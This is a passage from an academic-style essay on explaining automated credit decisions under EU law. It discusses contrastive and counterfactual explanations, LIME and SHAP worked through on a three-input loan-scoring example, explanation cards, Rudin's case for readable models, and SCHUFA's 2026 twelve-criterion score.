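By these standards, "12 in every 100 borrowers with your score default" is a poor answer for the applicant, because it gives a probability without a cause. A printout of everything that affected her score is also a poor answer. Miller calls this causal attribution, and argues that leaving a layperson to find the explanation in it is not the same as explaining. A better reply would mention the missed payments and let her ask a follow-up question, such as why the bank lent to her colleague.

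Later authors have largely accepted the point about contrast. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats counterfactual explanations as embodying Miller's principles. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, also accept it but argue that legal decisions need explanations in the form of arguments that people can challenge. One method they describe uses a rule for each side and a third rule that decides which prevails. In the loan example, a steady income might count for the applicant and missed payments against her, and the third rule might give the missed payments priority. She could then dispute that priority. But a scoring model that adds up points or combines hundreds of branching rules does not work this way, so the argument may not match how the model reached its decision.

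The claim that *all* such questions are contrastive is more doubtful. Miller reports that Van Bouwel and Weber reject it because people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity and want the whole causal chain. An auditor who asks how a scoring system works may also want the whole chain.

A larger problem with using Miller's findings as a legal standard is that they describe how people explain things to each other, which is often in order to persuade. Miller notes that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes work better if the aim is to win trust or get someone to act. A bank with that aim could select the causes that make its refusal look most reasonable. The GDPR doesn't allow this, because it requires the bank to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied.

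### Completeness against intelligibility

A complete explanation of the applicant's score would include everything that affected it. Lewis called the whole truth about an event's causal history its "whole explanation" and thought it very unlikely that anyone could ever convey it. The company can print out its entire model, but no letter of readable length can fully describe how the model works if it treats many combinations of inputs differently. Even 30 yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations (2 to the power of 30).

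Some philosophers keep completeness as the ideal. Peter Railton imagined an "ideal explanatory text" containing every relevant cause and law, and held that ordinary explanations succeed by conveying parts of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* raises two objections. Railton's test is too easy to pass, because stating that the ideal text is more than a hundred words long would count as explanatory. It is also unclear how information that people cannot know or grasp gives them understanding.

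So the bank has to leave things out, and every omission could mislead. This is less of a problem once the question is fixed, because a short answer can completely explain why one outcome happened rather than another. "Without the missed payments you would have had 595 points" fully answers why the bank refused the applicant rather than accepted her, at least if no other single change would have been enough. But someone still has to choose the question, and the best choice depends on what the recipient wants to do.

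| Purpose | What the explanation needs | What it can omit |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the data | The data used about her and their source | How the model combines them |
| Contest the decision | The facts that decided the result, the rule applied to them and any legally doubtful factor | Lawful factors too small to matter |
| Do better next time | Changes within her power that would be enough | Factors she cannot change |
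| Audit the system | The model, its data and its results for many people | Very little |

These purposes can conflict. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, describes a bank's system that rejected an applicant but would have approved her if she were 50 or younger. She can't become younger, but she might succeed next time if she cancelled her credit cards. If the bank mentions only the cards, it gives her useful advice but withholds the fact she would need for an age discrimination claim.

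The bank usually doesn't know what she wants the explanation for, and she may not know until she has read the letter. Since the GDPR right exists mainly so that people can contest decisions, the explanation should at least give her enough information to do that. Advice on how to do better is a welcome addition but cannot replace that information.

### A lender that tosses a coin

A lender that tossed a coin for each application and refused everyone who got tails could explain any refusal completely by saying, "We tossed a coin and it came up tails." This explanation is true and anyone can understand it. It even answers the contrastive question of why an applicant was refused when her neighbour, who got heads, was not. But it doesn't justify the refusal. A lottery can be a fair way to divide something scarce between people with equal claims, but this lender isn't doing that, and it has learned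 nothing about whether the applicant can repay.

Now suppose the lender is embarrassed about deciding by coin toss. After the toss, an employee looks through the applicant's file, finds that her debts are high, and writes to her that the lender refused her for this reason. High debts might well justify a refusal, but the letter's explanation is false because the coin decided the outcome. If she believes the letter, she could spend a year paying off her debts, apply again and be refused because of another coin toss.

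Górski argues that consumers need justification more than technical explanation. He borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (the reasons that support it). A judge has to give legal reasons for a decision but needn't disclose which neurons fired during the case, and cannot simply reply that an expert witness decided the matter. In Górski's view, a bank similarly should not cite a score instead of giving reasons.

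Górski's argument rests partly on the purpose of technical explanations, which developers need to find errors and improve models. He observes that lawyers who saw the output of such tools in earlier studies were unsure how to interpret it. A bank that passes this kind of output on to consumers can formally comply without helping them, which he calls "regulatory fiction". He wants banks to give an argument that links the facts of the case to the relevant legal and contractual rules. One such rule, in the Consumer Credit Directive, requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's finances.

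Despite his title, Górski wants to keep explanations, and he reads the right to an explanation broadly enough to include a justification. This reading is persuasive up to a point, because "you lost 55 points for two missed payments" leaves out why missed payments should count and whether 55 points is reasonable.

But the applicant can't test a justification unless she knows what the lender actually did. The letter about her debts would pass as a good justification until somebody found out about the coin. Hospes and colleagues also note that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. The comparison with judges is also weaker than it looks, because a court of appeal reviews a judge's written reasons and may overturn the judgment if they are bad. If a bank's letter gives bad reasons, the score stays the same and the bank can write another letter.

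The danger is growing because plausible reasons are now easy to produce. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications from a case file and the output of explanation tools. He warns that the models can present false information as fact, and proposes logical rules to constrain them. Those rules would have to check the draft against what the scoring system did as well as against lending law. Otherwise, a draft could pass while giving reasons that played no part in the decision.

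### How public authorities give reasons

Administrative law has dealt with this problem for much longer. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's administration to give reasons for its decisions, and general principles of EU law place a similar duty on national authorities when they apply EU law. According to established case law, the reasons must let the person understand the decision and let a court review it, but they need not cover every relevant fact and point of law. The detail required depends on the context, including the person's interest in an explanation.

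The EU courts distinguish between missing reasons and bad ones. An authority that gives no adequate reasons breaches a procedural requirement, while one that clearly states a bad reason meets that requirement but can still lose on the substance. This corresponds fairly closely to the difference between explaining a decision and justifying it. A legal system needs both, because a court has to know the reason for a decision before it can reject that reason.

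The authority must also, in principle, give its reasons with the decision rather than wait until somebody sues, which makes it harder to invent them afterwards. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, by contrast, a deployer explains its decision only when the affected person asks, which may be weeks later.

An authority that relies on an opaque system may be unable to give reasons for its decisions. Górski cites a 2022 judgment in which the CJEU recognised that people may lose their right to an effective remedy if nobody can trace why an AI system produced a result. He also describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials relied on a risk-assessment system and could give no better reason for their decisions than the system's output.

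Private lenders have no general duty of this kind, and Article 41 of the Charter does not bind them. They are also usually freer than an authority to choose whom they deal with. But being refused a loan can affect someone's life as much as being refused benefits, which is a good argument for the separate rights in credit and AI law.

### Whether algorithms face a double standard

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan worry in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that people expect too much of algorithms because they overestimate how transparent humans are. They review evidence that human decision-making is often opaque. For example, a loan officer may sincerely blame a "weak application" when the applicant's accent was the deciding factor. Zerilli and his co-authors conclude that explanations of algorithms should resemble the reasons we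 accept from people, which refer to beliefs and goals, rather than describe a system's inner workings. Górski makes much the same point in the remark about the judge's neurons.

The objection is a good one against demanding source code or a full list of weights. It is weaker against current EU law, which generally requires only an intelligible account, like the one expected from a loan officer.

There are also good reasons to ask somewhat more of an algorithm than of a loan officer. One officer's prejudice affects the people that officer sees, while a scoring product sold to twenty banks can turn down the same person twenty times. An officer can answer follow-up questions, and most people have a rough idea of how other people think. They don't have a similar understanding of a scoring model, which can give weight to a combination of facts that no officer would consider a reason. Describing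 the model as if it had beliefs might therefore make it sound more sensible than it is.

An algorithm is also easier to test than a person. Nobody can rerun a loan officer's interview with an applicant who has a different accent, but a bank can change one input to its algorithm and score the application again within seconds. It isn't unfair to expect a more reliable answer from the algorithm when it is so easy to get. And if human decisions are as opaque as Zerilli and his co-authors argue, that could equally be a reason to demand better explanations from humans.

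Their objection does identify a gap in the law. The GDPR's right to an explanation, Article 86 of the AI Act and the explanation right in the Consumer Credit Directive apply only when a decision involves automated processing or an AI system. If a loan officer reads the applicant's file on paper, dislikes her and turns her down, none of the three entitles her to an explanation.

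## Explaining a result by its inputs

Two common kinds of explanation come from rerunning a model on altered data and comparing the results. Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the result. A counterfactual explanation describes changes to the inputs that would have changed the result.

Neither method requires anyone to look inside the model, so a bank can explain a result from a model that nobody could understand by reading it, and keep the model secret. Computer scientists call these methods "post-hoc" because they are used after the model is built, and "local" because they explain one result at a time.

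### A scoring model with three inputs

Suppose a bank asks an applicant whether she has a job (J), whether she has savings (S), and whether she has lived at her address for a long time (A). Each letter is 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Score = 20 + 20J + 10S + 10A + 20JS

Everyone starts with 20 points. A job adds 20, savings add 10 and long residence adds 10. The last term adds another 20 points only for people with both a job and savings, because J times S is zero if either is missing. The bank lends to anyone with at least 60 points.

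One applicant has lived at her address for years but has no job and no savings. She scores 30, and the bank refuses her. If the bank changes her answers and runs the model again, it gets these results:

| Applicant | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As she is | 30 | Refused |
| With a job | 50 | Refused |
| With savings | 40 | Refused |
| With a job and savings | 80 | Loan |

Anyone who sees this table can understand the refusal. For a model with hundreds of inputs, such a table would be too large to fit in a letter, so explanation methods compress it into a few numbers or a sentence, which loses some of the information.

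### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is based on the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near a single case. LIME creates many artificial variants of the case and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, and gives the most influence to the variants closest to the original. The weights in this formula are the explanation. To choose the formula, LIME minimises the sum of the formula's complexity and its mismatch with the model near the case.

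This can be useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to sort messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of the test messages right. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, almost all of them about atheism. The program would probably have failed on messages from other sources.

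A simplified version of LIME could fit a sum to the four cases in the applicant's table. If all four count equally, the best-fitting sum gives a job 30 points and savings 20. If the case with both changes counts for almost nothing, because it is furthest from her real situation, the sum gives a job 20 points and savings 10. The bank could defend either weighting, but neither sum matches the model exactly. The first puts her current score at 25 instead of 30. With both a job and savings, she would score 80, but the second sum predicts 60.

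No weighted sum can match this model, because a sum can't represent a bonus that depends on two inputs together. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful explanation of this form. They suggest estimating the mismatch and showing it to the user.

### SHAP and the choice of a reference person

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that LIME and five other methods all explain a result as a sum of contributions. They proved that only one way of dividing up the result meets three conditions:

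- the contributions and the starting value add up to the model's actual output;
- an input that is missing gets a contribution of zero;
- if the model changes so that an input adds more, or the same amount, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution does not fall.

The solution is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee called their version SHAP. The calculation starts from a reference, replaces the reference's data with the applicant's one input at a time, and records how the score changes at each step. The size of a step can depend on the order, so the method averages over all possible orders. For input i, the formula is:

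φ(i) = Σ [ |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T and i) − v(T) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set T of inputs that excludes i. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in T come before i. The score v(T) is what the model returns when the inputs in T have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference's values. The second bracket is the change in this score when i is added to T.

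The applicant has long residence but no job or savings, and scores 30. Someone with all three scores 80. Taking away that person's job first lowers the score from 80 to 40, a loss of 40. Taking it away after the savings lowers the score from 50 to 30, a loss of 20. The job's average contribution to the difference is therefore −30. The same calculation for savings gives losses of 30 and 10, an average of −20. Residence contributes 0 because both people have it. The contributions add up to −50, the difference between the two scores.

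The result looks very different if the reference person has none of the three and scores 20. The applicant differs from this person only in her long residence.

| Reference person | Job | Savings | Residence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has all three (80 points) | −30 | −20 | 0 |
| Has none (20 points) | 0 | 0 | +10 |

Both rows are correct. The reference person is the foil in a contrastive question, so the first row explains why she scored 30 rather than 80, and the second explains why she scored 30 rather than 20. Only the first does much to explain why the bank refused her.

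In practice, SHAP usually compares a person with the average over a data set. If half the people in it had all three and half had none, the average score would be 50, and the applicant's contributions would be −15 for the job, −10 for savings and +5 for residence. A different mix would give different numbers, so if a letter reports "no job: −15", she needs a description of the comparison group to interpret it.

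Finding a job would raise her score from 30 to 50, which is still short of the 60 she needs. She could also misread the first row as showing that a job would be enough, because her lack of one has the largest number, −30, and she is 30 points short. That figure is an average of 40 and 20, and only the 20 applies to someone without savings.

The bonus causes this problem. Without it, the contributions would be −20 and −10, matching the 20 and 10 that a job and savings would add to her score. SHAP values can therefore work well as advice for models that add up separate effects. They are harder to interpret when inputs interact, which is common in the complex models that most need explaining.

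An exact calculation requires considering every possible set of inputs, so programs normally estimate the answer. Many of them assume that the inputs vary independently, so they mix one person's data with another's. This can create people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with fifteen years in the same job, and the explanation then depends partly on how the model scores these impossible applicants.

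### The nearest change that would have worked

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining a decision by describing how the inputs would have had to differ for the outcome to change. Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued in the same year that the GDPR contained no right to an explanation of a specific decision, but the three suggested that companies could provide this kind anyway. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000.

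Under their definition, a counterfactual explanation names certain inputs and their values, and then gives other values that would have led to a different score if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, it changes the inputs as little as possible. To find it, a program looks for altered data x′ that minimise:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered data x′, and y′ is the score she needs. The first term is large when f(x′) is far from y′, and the second measures how far the altered data are from her real data. The program raises the weight λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

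The explanation depends heavily on how the program measures distance, because there is no obvious way to compare €1,000 of income with one missed payment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people and adding up the results. With this measure, the program tends to leave most inputs unchanged, so the explanation stays short.

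They tested several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance test score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and a test score of 18.3. With a plain squared distance, the program's answer was that the student would get an average prediction with a grade average of 8.4, which is far outside the normal range. With the recommended measure, it left the grade average unchanged and raised the test score to 34.9.

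The smallest change that would bring the loan applicant to at least 60 points is having both a job and savings. The bank could write, "With a job and savings, you would have scored 80 and received the loan." In Dun & Bradstreet, the CJEU suggested that this kind of statement could be sufficient. It is more useful to her than the SHAP values because it lists everything she would have needed to get the loan, although it leaves out her long residence.

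The three-input model has only one counterfactual for her. Real models usually have many, and Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several, since the nearest one may involve something they can't change. Researchers also disagree on what counts as a counterfactual. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) lists possible requirements, such as that every case must have at least one explanation, or that the stated change must be certain to alter the decision. It finds that different combinations of these requirements define different types of counterfactual.

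The smallest change that alters the result can also be meaningless. The same kind of search finds changes to a photograph that people can barely see but that make an image classifier give it a completely different label. Wachter and colleagues conclude that whether the altered data are possible matters at least as much as how close they are to the original.

### Methods that disagree, and who chooses between them

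Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one had often found that two methods disagreed about the same prediction. They cared whether the methods picked out the same main factors, put them in the same order and gave them the same sign. One interviewee had seen a loan refusal where one method treated a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another treated it as a reason against. Different numbers alone did not worry the interviewees, because the methods measure different things.

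Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four data sets. The methods disagreed more about 1,000 German loan applicants, described by 20 inputs, than about 4,937 criminal defendants, described by seven, perhaps only because 20 inputs can be ranked in more ways. The disagreement was at least as strong for a neural network as for a simpler statistical model. When practitioners had to choose between conflicting explanations, 86% of their responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or showed that they did not know how to choose.

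Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. In the loan example, the job counts for −30 or 0 depending on the reference person, and both figures are correct. But somebody has to choose which figure goes into the letter, and the applicant won't know there was a choice.

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) therefore distinguish two situations. A company that develops software for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand it, so it has an incentive to look for the most helpful explanation. A bank that has refused a loan knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it, so it has an incentive to pick one that is hard to contest. Post-hoc methods let the bank choose among many explanations, and an outsider can't tell how it chose.

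The bank in the example could compare the applicant with the person who has nothing and write, "Your long residence earned you 10 points, and no factor lowered your score." This is true relative to that reference person, but the applicant couldn't use it to contest the refusal.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations cannot achieve the law's aims where the parties' interests conflict. They think testing a system's decisions directly is usually better than testing its explanations. To leave the bank no discretion, lawmakers would have to ban black-box models and require interpretable or otherwise constrained ones.

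Their criticism of unregulated choice is convincing, but the law has changed since they wrote. The draft AI Act they discussed did not yet contain Article 86, and the CJEU had not yet required companies to explain the procedure they actually applied. The letter about long residence would probably fail that requirement, because it doesn't let the applicant understand how the bank reached its refusal. A regulator could also prescribe a reference, such as the average successful applicant. This would reduce the bank's options, but the bank could still choose the method and its settings, or which of several counterfactuals to mention.

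### What a recipient can safely conclude

Even an honest explanation can support fewer conclusions than people expect. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) considers someone who sees only the attributions and wants to answer a simple question, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower her score. The paper treats answering that question as a statistical test between two possible descriptions of the model.

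Bilodeau and colleagues prove their result for methods that are both "complete" and "linear", as SHAP is. A method is complete if its contributions add up to the gap between the person's score and the reference score. It is linear if, when the model handles inputs separately, each contribution depends only on that input's own effect. They prove that, without further assumptions, nobody can be sure of doing better than random guessing with such a method if the model belongs to a sufficiently rich class, as ordinary neural networks do.

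This is because the contributions must add up to a gap that depends partly on how the model treats people very unlike the applicant. Two models can therefore produce identical attributions for her even though a higher income would raise her score in one and lower it in the other.

An input can therefore have an effect even when its contribution is zero. In the loan example, the job counts for zero when the applicant is compared with the person who has nothing, although a job would add 20 points to the applicant's score. Bilodeau and colleagues found that researchers studying clinical trials had wrongly interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that certain admission criteria had no effect on the survival results.

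The main theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that SHAP will mislead every loan applicant. However, Bilodeau and colleagues found failures in experiments on eight standard data sets. They recommend deciding on the exact question first, then running the model many times to answer it. For the three-input model, the four runs in the table are enough to answer any question the applicant might ask about a job and savings.

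A richer explanation can sometimes solve the problem too. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attribution can fail even for very simple functions when some inputs are correlated, and proposes assigning contributions to groups of inputs instead. In the loan example, a job and savings as a group contribute −50 compared with the person who has all three, and the applicant would gain exactly 50 by getting both.

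Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extend the criticism to counterfactuals. They start from what the recipient already knows about the type of model and from her own result, which rules out some models of that type. They call an explanation informative if it also narrows down what the model could predict for other people. SHAP values and ordinary counterfactuals do not do this if the model can be arbitrarily complex.

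Imagine a model with so many branches that it would approve a loan applicant with €5,000 in savings but refuse her with €4,990 or €5,010. A letter stating that she would have received the loan with €5,000 would be true, but she couldn't conclude anything from it about a slightly different amount. Günther and colleagues prove that collecting any finite number of explanations from other applicants wouldn't solve this problem.

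A counterfactual is informative, even for a complex model, if it is the nearest one, because the recipient then learns that the model refuses everyone whose data are closer to hers than the counterfactual. But the programs that companies use search for a close counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the closest. An explanation is also informative if the model is simple enough, such as a decision tree with a limited number of levels, and the recipient knows about the limit.

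This test is strict, and it matters less for contesting a past decision than for planning a new application. A single counterfactual fails it because it gives the result for only one exact set of data. But if the applicant did have €5,000 in an account that the bank overlooked, that one result is all she needs to contest the decision. Günther and colleagues consider such explanations useful for exploring data and finding software errors. They also treat informativeness as a minimum requirement, so an explanation could pass the test and still be of little use.

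### From an explanation to a plan

People who receive a counterfactual are likely to read it as advice. Actions that a person can take to get a better result from the system are called algorithmic recourse. The counterfactual "With a job and savings, you would have received the loan" describes a change in the data while everything else stays the same. In real life, one change usually causes others, so the counterfactual may not work as a plan for getting the loan.

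Suppose the applicant finds a job in another town and spends her first savings on moving. She now has a job but neither savings nor long residence, and her score is 40. The model would have given her 50 if she had found a job without moving. A job can also help her indirectly, because a regular salary makes it easier to save. The counterfactual lists a job and savings as separate changes, although the first may well lead to the second.

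Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causes. They argue that accurate causal models are difficult to build and to explain to a layperson, and that treating inputs as independent works well for finding errors in a file. This reasoning holds up well if the applicant wants to correct her data, since a wrong entry about her savings doesn't affect her job. But it is weak if she wants advice, because her actions will have consequences that the explanation ignores.

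Some recommendations make little sense. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) describes a method that recommended borrowers pay 30 to 59 days late less often, but 60 to 89 days late more often. It also warns that people may find it hard to distinguish changing the system's answer from changing the world. The applicant could earn the points for savings by borrowing €3,000 from her sister for a week and showing the bank her account balance, but she would be no better able to repay a loan.

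If many applicants did this, savings would predict repayment less well, and the bank would have a good reason to retrain its model. Retraining would also harm applicants who followed the advice honestly. Suppose the applicant stays in her home, finds a job and saves for two years, expecting to score 80. During that time, the bank retrains the model on data from newer borrowers, and the new version gives only 10 points for a job and no bonus for combining it with savings. She scores 50, and the bank refuses her again.

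*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) says that supporters of such explanations tend to assume, among other things, that the model is stable and that its result has only two possible values. The second assumption can leave out useful information when interest rates vary. An applicant may learn that a higher income would get her a loan, but not that the loan would carry a high interest rate. Reducing her debts might have qualified her for a lower rate.

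The paper also reports a proposal that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. The bank would then have to lend to the applicant if she did what the letter described, even if it had since retrained its model. This would protect people who spend years following the advice, but it could force the bank to ignore new evidence about who repays. It seems more realistic for the promise to expire after a fixed period and to hold only if the rest of her file stays roughly the same. The bank would then have to know how much her other data could change before the advice stopped working.

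### Explanation Cards

Explanation cards would provide this kind of information. Günther and colleagues proposed them in 2026, partly in response to the results on uninformative explanations. They describe a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and advises her to increase the balance to $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year, and apply again at 34.

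By then, her age and income will differ from the data in the explanation. Her plan therefore depends on assumptions about the model, and the card is meant to show her which of them hold:

- Monotonicity means that going further than the advice does no harm. If a balance of $14,000 is enough, so is $20,000.
- Stability of the counterfactual means that the model approves everyone within a certain range around the suggested data. The applicant can then be a little older or earn a little more without losing the loan.
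- Stability around the input means that the model refuses everyone within a certain range around her present data, and that the same change would get all of them the loan.

The third property shows whether the refusal depended on a quirk in her data. It would also let her compare her case with that of a friend in a similar position.

Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with either kind of stability is informative, even if the whole model is very complex. Monotonicity alone is not enough, because it covers only people who match the suggested data exactly in every other respect, and almost nobody does. The size of the range also matters. An explanation could be stable only for changes of a few cents, and the card would show this.

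Their sample loan card uses old German credit data, with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM). It contains the following information:

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision and advice | The applicant has no savings. She should open a savings account and increase her savings to 100 DM. |
| When the advice holds | It works as long as her savings are above 100 DM and she does not open a checking account. Her housing and any other loans make no difference. |
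| Warning | Changes in other data, such as her job or the number of people who depend on her financially, may alter the decision. |
| Similar applicants | People under 26.5 years old with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings are refused for the same reason and get the same advice. |

The condition about the checking account is odd, and a plain counterfactual would not have included it. An applicant who opened an ordinary bank account to receive her salary could lose the benefit of following the advice. With the card, she can avoid this or ask the bank why such an account should matter, so the card could help her contest the decision as well as plan her next application.

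A card for the three-input model could say, "You need both a job and savings. Moving house will not affect this." The second sentence is correct because someone with a job and savings but no long residence scores 70. The card would have kept the applicant from relying on a job alone, and reassured her that she could move for work as long as she kept enough money to count as savings.

Günther and colleagues designed a card for the doctor who uses SHAP. It plots the values of the 50 patients most similar to the patient in question. Two dotted lines mark how far the prediction could rise or fall if only a patient's age changed. If the lines are far apart, the doctor should not read the plot as showing the effect of age. This card is more technical than the loan card and would probably not suit a loan applicant.

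No one has yet tested the cards in user studies. The extra conditions might help applicants or make the letter so complicated that they stop reading. A study could give some people a card and others only the counterfactual, then ask both groups which of several plans would get them the loan.

It is also unclear how well the method would work for the models that are hardest to explain. The loan card comes from a single decision tree, which divides applicants by thresholds, such as savings above or below 100 DM. Those thresholds directly give the range in which the advice holds. A neural network has no such thresholds, so a bank would need another way to find a safe range and prove that it contains no exceptions.

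The card also doesn't solve the two main problems with recourse. It includes a warning that changes in other data may matter, but no prediction of which changes will follow from the advice. Its guarantee applies only to the current model, and the sample card has no expiry date. If the bank retrained the model a month later, the applicant could meet every condition on the card and still be refused.

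Finally, the bank would write the card itself, and it would have the incentives that Bordt and colleagues described in 2022. The applicant can't check the range, because she sees only her own result. A market surveillance authority with access to the model could test it on invented applicants within the range and look for refusals. One refusal would prove the card wrong, but the card could still be wrong even after thousands of approvals.

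## Models that can be read directly, and language models that state reasons

A lender wouldn't need a separate method to explain its model if the model were simple enough for people to read. An employer that screens job applicants with a language model can get fluent reasons for any recommendation, but those reasons may not be what led the model to make it.

### Rudin's argument for readable models

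In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018; journal version 2019), Rudin rejects the practice of explaining opaque models from outside. One premise is that such an explanation can never match the model completely. If it did, it would be a readable model that works just as well, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and a loan applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

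The other premise is that readable models often predict as well as opaque ones. Rudin makes this claim mainly for structured data, meaning tables with interpretable columns such as income or missed payments, and less confidently for photographs. If both premises hold, a bank that chooses an opaque model risks giving false explanations and gains nothing in accuracy. Rudin therefore suggests a rule forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would require companies to report how well readable models perform on the same task.

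An explanation can also reproduce a model's results using inputs that the model doesn't use. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a formula that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the formula could match COMPAS scores even if COMPAS never used race.

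The first premise is too strong for explanations of a single decision. "With a job and savings, you would have received the loan" describes one run of the model and can be entirely true without copying the model. Rudin instead objects to such counterfactuals because the smallest sufficient change may differ between people and because facts outside the database also matter. The premise applies better to methods such as LIME, which replace the model with a simpler one.

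### What a readable model costs in accuracy

Rudin's best-known evidence comes from an algorithm called CORELS, which searches past cases for a short list of rules. It minimises:

share of cases the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects at least 1% of the cases. For data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS found three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest.

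This list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The length of the COMPAS questionnaire is also a disadvantage, because if staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of questionnaires will contain a mistake.

However, COMPAS is a weak benchmark. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin notes that it would probably be readable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a secret questionnaire was no better than three rules, but it does not show that three rules can match the best machine learning.

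In a broader test, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven readable models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. The readable models were additive, which means they sum the separate effects of each input. After 68,500 runs, the researchers found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

This supports Rudin's second premise for tables of data, but a readable model can still be less accurate on a particular lender's data. If a lender gives up one percentage point of accuracy on 100,000 applications, it makes 1,000 more mistakes, including refusals of people who would have repaid. Rudin's rule allows for this, since it bans an opaque model only where a readable one does equally well. The rule does not settle how much accuracy a lender should give up when the readable model is less accurate.

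A model can also be readable to an expert but of little use to the person it scores. Rudin cites research suggesting that people can keep about seven things in mind at once. A sum with 300 terms is far beyond that, even if each term is easy to understand. Size matters less for a decision tree, because an applicant only needs the few questions on her own path, whereas every term in a sum can affect her result.

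### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA now publishes the points behind its score. Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that the agency introduced a new score on 17 March 2026, which uses twelve criteria instead of about 250 pieces of data. The score is the sum of the points for each criterion, on a scale from 100 to 999. SCHUFA calls the new score the world's first completely transparent credit score.

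The table shows eight of the criteria and the points that an invented consumer would receive.

| Criterion | Possible points | Her situation | Her points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | None | 264 |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past year | 0–117 | None | 117 |
| Inquiries from outside banking in the past year | 0–99 | Two | 71 |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | Twelve years | 63 |
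| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | Seven years | 59 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | Ten years | 49 |
| Mortgage, or guarantee for one | 0 or 55 | None | 0 |
| Instalment loans | 0, 9 or 19 | None | 9 |
| Subtotal | | | 632 |

BBVA's *The new SCHUFA score* also lists the other four, which concern recent instalment loans, the longest remaining loan term, the newest credit line and an identity check. Together they are worth up to 201 points, so her full score is between 632 and 833.

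Suppose she moves to another city, changes her phone provider and orders furniture on account. The move reduces her address points from 63 to 0. If the phone company and the shop both ask SCHUFA about her, more than 28 days apart, she then has four inquiries from outside banking, and SCHUFA gives no points for that many. In total she loses 134 points, although she has not missed a payment.

She can calculate this loss without knowing her points for the other criteria, because an address or an inquiry has the same effect for everyone. She could not do this if the inputs interacted, as a job and savings did in the three-input model.

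One action can still affect several criteria. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people without a credit card, but none for the first six months after getting one. After a year they get 23 points, still one fewer than without a card. SCHUFA also counts the application as an inquiry, which reduces a top score of 117 on that criterion to 82. Someone who gets a first credit card can therefore immediately lose 59 points across these two criteria. Outsiders could hardly have discovered this if SCHUFA had kept the points secret.

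The table doesn't cover every effect of a payment default. While a default is unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells companies that the default exists. Once the debt is settled, the person gets 100 points for this criterion, then 135 after a year and 152 after two. An inquiry from a debt collector also lowers the score for twelve months, but SCHUFA's description of the criterion doesn't give the number of points.

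Huertas reports that SCHUFA says its corporate customers tested the new score and confirmed its high predictive accuracy. The tests would be good evidence for Rudin's second premise because the score is in commercial use, but Huertas doesn't give their results.

### What consumers still can't work out

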